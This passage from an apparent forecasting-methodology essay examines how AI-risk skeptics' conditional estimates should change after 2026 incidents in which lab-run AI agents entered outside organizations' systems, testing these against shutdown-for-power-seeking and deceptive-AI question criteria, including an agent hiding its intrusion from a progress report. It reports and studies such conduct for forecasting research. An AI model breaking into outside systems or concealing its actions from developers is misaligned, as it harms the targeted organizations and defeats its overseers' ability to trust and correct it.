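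McCaslin and colleagues propose surveying their participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether the new estimates of P(U) resemble the ones the trees implied. This could work for fairly likely events, but it is a poor test of flags because most of them will not have happened. The hypothetical skeptic who would rise from 0.1% to 1% after METR's finding should fall only to 0.091% without it, and nobody could detect that change in a survey of eight people after seven years of other news.

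In a stronger version, researchers would ask the same people every year for P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), without showing them their old answers. They would also ask about an unrelated danger, such as an engineered pandemic. If a person's estimate for AI rose sharply after an event while their pandemic estimate did not change, the event would be a more plausible cause than a general change of mood.

### Agents that entered outside systems

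In 2026, agents run by AI laboratories entered the systems of outside organizations, and pauses in the laboratories' work followed. A skeptic's conditional forecast applies to these incidents only if they meet the criteria she saw when she made it, although they look like the sort of evidence skeptics had asked for. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the skeptics' top cruxes tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI.

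Of the trees study's questions, the one about shutting down a power-seeking system by 2050 is the closest match. The table compares that question's conditions with an incident in which an agent enters an outside system and the laboratory then pauses its work.

| What the question requires | Whether such an incident meets it |
|---|---|
| The developers created the system themselves | Yes, if the laboratory was running its own model |
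| The system cost at least $5 million to develop | Very likely, for a leading model |
| It did at least one of seven listed things autonomously | Probably, since hacking is on the list, but not if someone had told it to enter that system |
| The developers tried to disable or destroy it, by choice or because a regulator made them | Unclear, because a pause can leave the system intact |
| They did so after the behavior | Yes, if the pause counts as an attempt to disable it |

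Most of the difficulty comes from the word "disable", which the criteria don't define. A laboratory that stops an agent during an intrusion has disabled that copy of the model. If that is enough, the question is very easy to satisfy, because almost any operator would stop an agent it caught breaking into someone else's computers. But the $5 million condition suggests that the writers meant the whole model. On that reading, a laboratory could halt training for weeks, add safeguards and start again without having tried to disable the system.

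The criteria are also loose about cause. The interviewee described conflicts that "cause you to shut down" an AI, but the finished question requires only that the attempt come after the behavior. Read literally, it could count a laboratory retiring an old model for commercial reasons if the model had once taken over a crypto wallet in a test. The title of the public versions refers to a shutdown "due to" power-seeking, and Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* also requires that credible sources report the attempt. A laboratory that quietly deleted a dangerous model could therefore satisfy FRI's wording but not Manifold's.

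The question about deceptive AI by 2030 offers three ways to reach a yes, and an intrusion isn't enough for any of them.

One way to meet the condition begins when a system from one of the top three laboratories takes an action that its designers didn't intend. The action must lead to a fault analysis or inquiry that reports that the AI acted, or may have acted, deceptively toward its developers or operators. An unplanned intrusion followed by an investigation would meet most of these requirements, and the answer would then depend on whether the investigators found deception. Even passive concealment counts, so an agent that left its intrusion out of a progress report might qualify, but one that broke in openly and recorded every step would not.

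The question can also resolve yes if an unintended action causes at least $10,000 of damage and a panel of experts concludes that the AI was hiding its plan. An organization could spend that much investigating a break-in, but the criteria don't specify whether such costs count as damage. Someone would also have to convene the panel. The last way requires no incident, only a top laboratory's public report of deceptive behavior. None of the three ways includes a rule for deciding which laboratories count as top.

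An intrusion followed by a pause is therefore strong evidence for part of each question but does not settle either. Settling the power-seeking question also requires deciding what counts as disabling a system, and settling the deception question requires reading what the laboratories and investigators reported.

A shutdown would also surprise some people much less than others. The superforecasters had given it a 38% chance by 2050, and the concerned experts 54%. On Metaculus's public version of the power-seeking question, the community forecast was 70% in October 2024, though it came from only 12 people. Someone who gives the event a 70% chance can't consistently say it would multiply their estimate of AI risk by more than about 1.4.

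The date of a shutdown also matters, because the superforecasters gave a single conditional forecast that averages over shutdowns at any time before 2050. They might find one in 2026 more alarming than a later one because the behavior had arrived so soon, or less alarming because the developers had caught it while AI was still fairly easy to control.

### Why an estimate might not move

Suppose a skeptic puts AI risk at 0.25% and sees a 38% chance that a power-seeking system will be shut down by 2050. She says such a shutdown would raise her estimate to 0.6%, which implies that her estimate would fall to about 0.04% if none happened by then. An agent then enters an outside system and the laboratory pauses its work, but she still says 0.25%. She could have several reasons, each with different consequences for her other forecasts.

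She may think that the criteria haven't been met, because a pause isn't a shutdown. This is fair, but it rarely justifies leaving her estimate unchanged, because an agent hacking an outside organization makes a later shutdown more likely. If she now gives the shutdown an 80% chance and her conditional forecasts are the same, her estimate should already be about 0.49%. To stay at 0.25%, she would have to say that the incident didn't change the chance of a shutdown, or that one of her conditional forecasts has changed.

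She may instead say that she had expected the shutdown. In that case, most of the update should have happened earlier. If she thought the shutdown was 95% likely by the day before, her estimate should already have been about 0.57%, and it would be reasonable for it to barely change on the day. But if her estimate was 0.25% in 2023, in 2025 and after the event, that contradicts her explanation, unless her conditional forecasts changed along the way. Nobody can check this without her earlier answers, and people often remember having expected things that surprised them.

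The hardest case to judge is when she agrees that the event happened and that she hadn't expected it, but now thinks it means less than she used to. This may be an excuse, but it may also be correct, because her 0.6% was an average over many possible events. Suppose she had thought that four out of five qualifying shutdowns would be prompted by something minor, such as an AI opening a bank account, and would take her to 0.3%. The fifth would be prompted by something severe, such as an AI seizing weapons, and would take her to 1.8%, which makes the average 0.6%. If the minor kind happens, 0.3% is the right estimate, and she has kept her word even though she has moved much less than she said she would.

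She can't explain her unchanged estimate by saying that the developers' quick response cancelled out the bad news. The event she was asked about included an attempt to disable the system, so she should already have allowed for it in her 0.6%. Unrelated good news could explain it, though. If researchers had also made great progress on alignment that year, two real updates in opposite directions could have left her estimate unchanged.

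### Committing in writing

A commitment written before the event would make these explanations easier to tell apart. It should contain the date, the person's P(U) and P(c), and their estimates of the risk if the event happens and if it doesn't. It should also describe the mildest event that would meet the criteria and give a separate estimate for that case. The skeptic above would write down 0.3% for an unauthorized bank account and 1.8% for seized weapons. She would then be keeping her word if she moved only to 0.3% after the milder event, and it would be hard for her to dismiss the severe one as minor.

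The commitment should name someone else, preferably a person both camps trust, to judge whether the event happened. Otherwise, a skeptic who doesn't want to raise her estimate after a red flag, or a concerned person who doesn't want to lower his after a green one, can argue about the criteria. The judge should rule before anyone gives a new estimate. Each participant should then give a new P(U) without looking at the old commitment, then reread the commitment and explain any difference. The new estimate shows whether the person updated without prompting. If they didn't, the explanation shows whether they had a reason.

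Forecasting sites can publish dated conditional forecasts, which anyone could compare with what people say after an event. McCaslin and colleagues included four conditional pairs among the questions they put on Metaculus, each linking extinction caused by AI to one of four indicators. However, if different people are forecasting after the event, the crowd's estimate may change only because its membership has. McCaslin and colleagues also suspected that such complex questions would attract few forecasters. The power-seeking question had 12, which seems to support this.

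One objection to promising to adopt a particular number is that it could make a forecaster ignore relevant details she couldn't have foreseen. It seems better for her to promise to explain any departure from the number. She can also list in advance the reasons for departing from it that she would accept. For example, a skeptic might write that a break-in should count for less if the agent was following its instructions.

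People may also become more cautious when they know that others will check their answers. A skeptic who would privately go from 0.1% to 10% might write 0.5% to avoid embarrassment, which would make the red flag look much weaker than it is. Researchers could reduce this pressure by keeping names confidential, as FRI did with aliases in the adversarial collaboration, while matching each person's answers over time. They could also compare the confidential numbers with public ones. If skeptics name large red flags only in confidence, their public statements will understate how much the evidence could change their minds.
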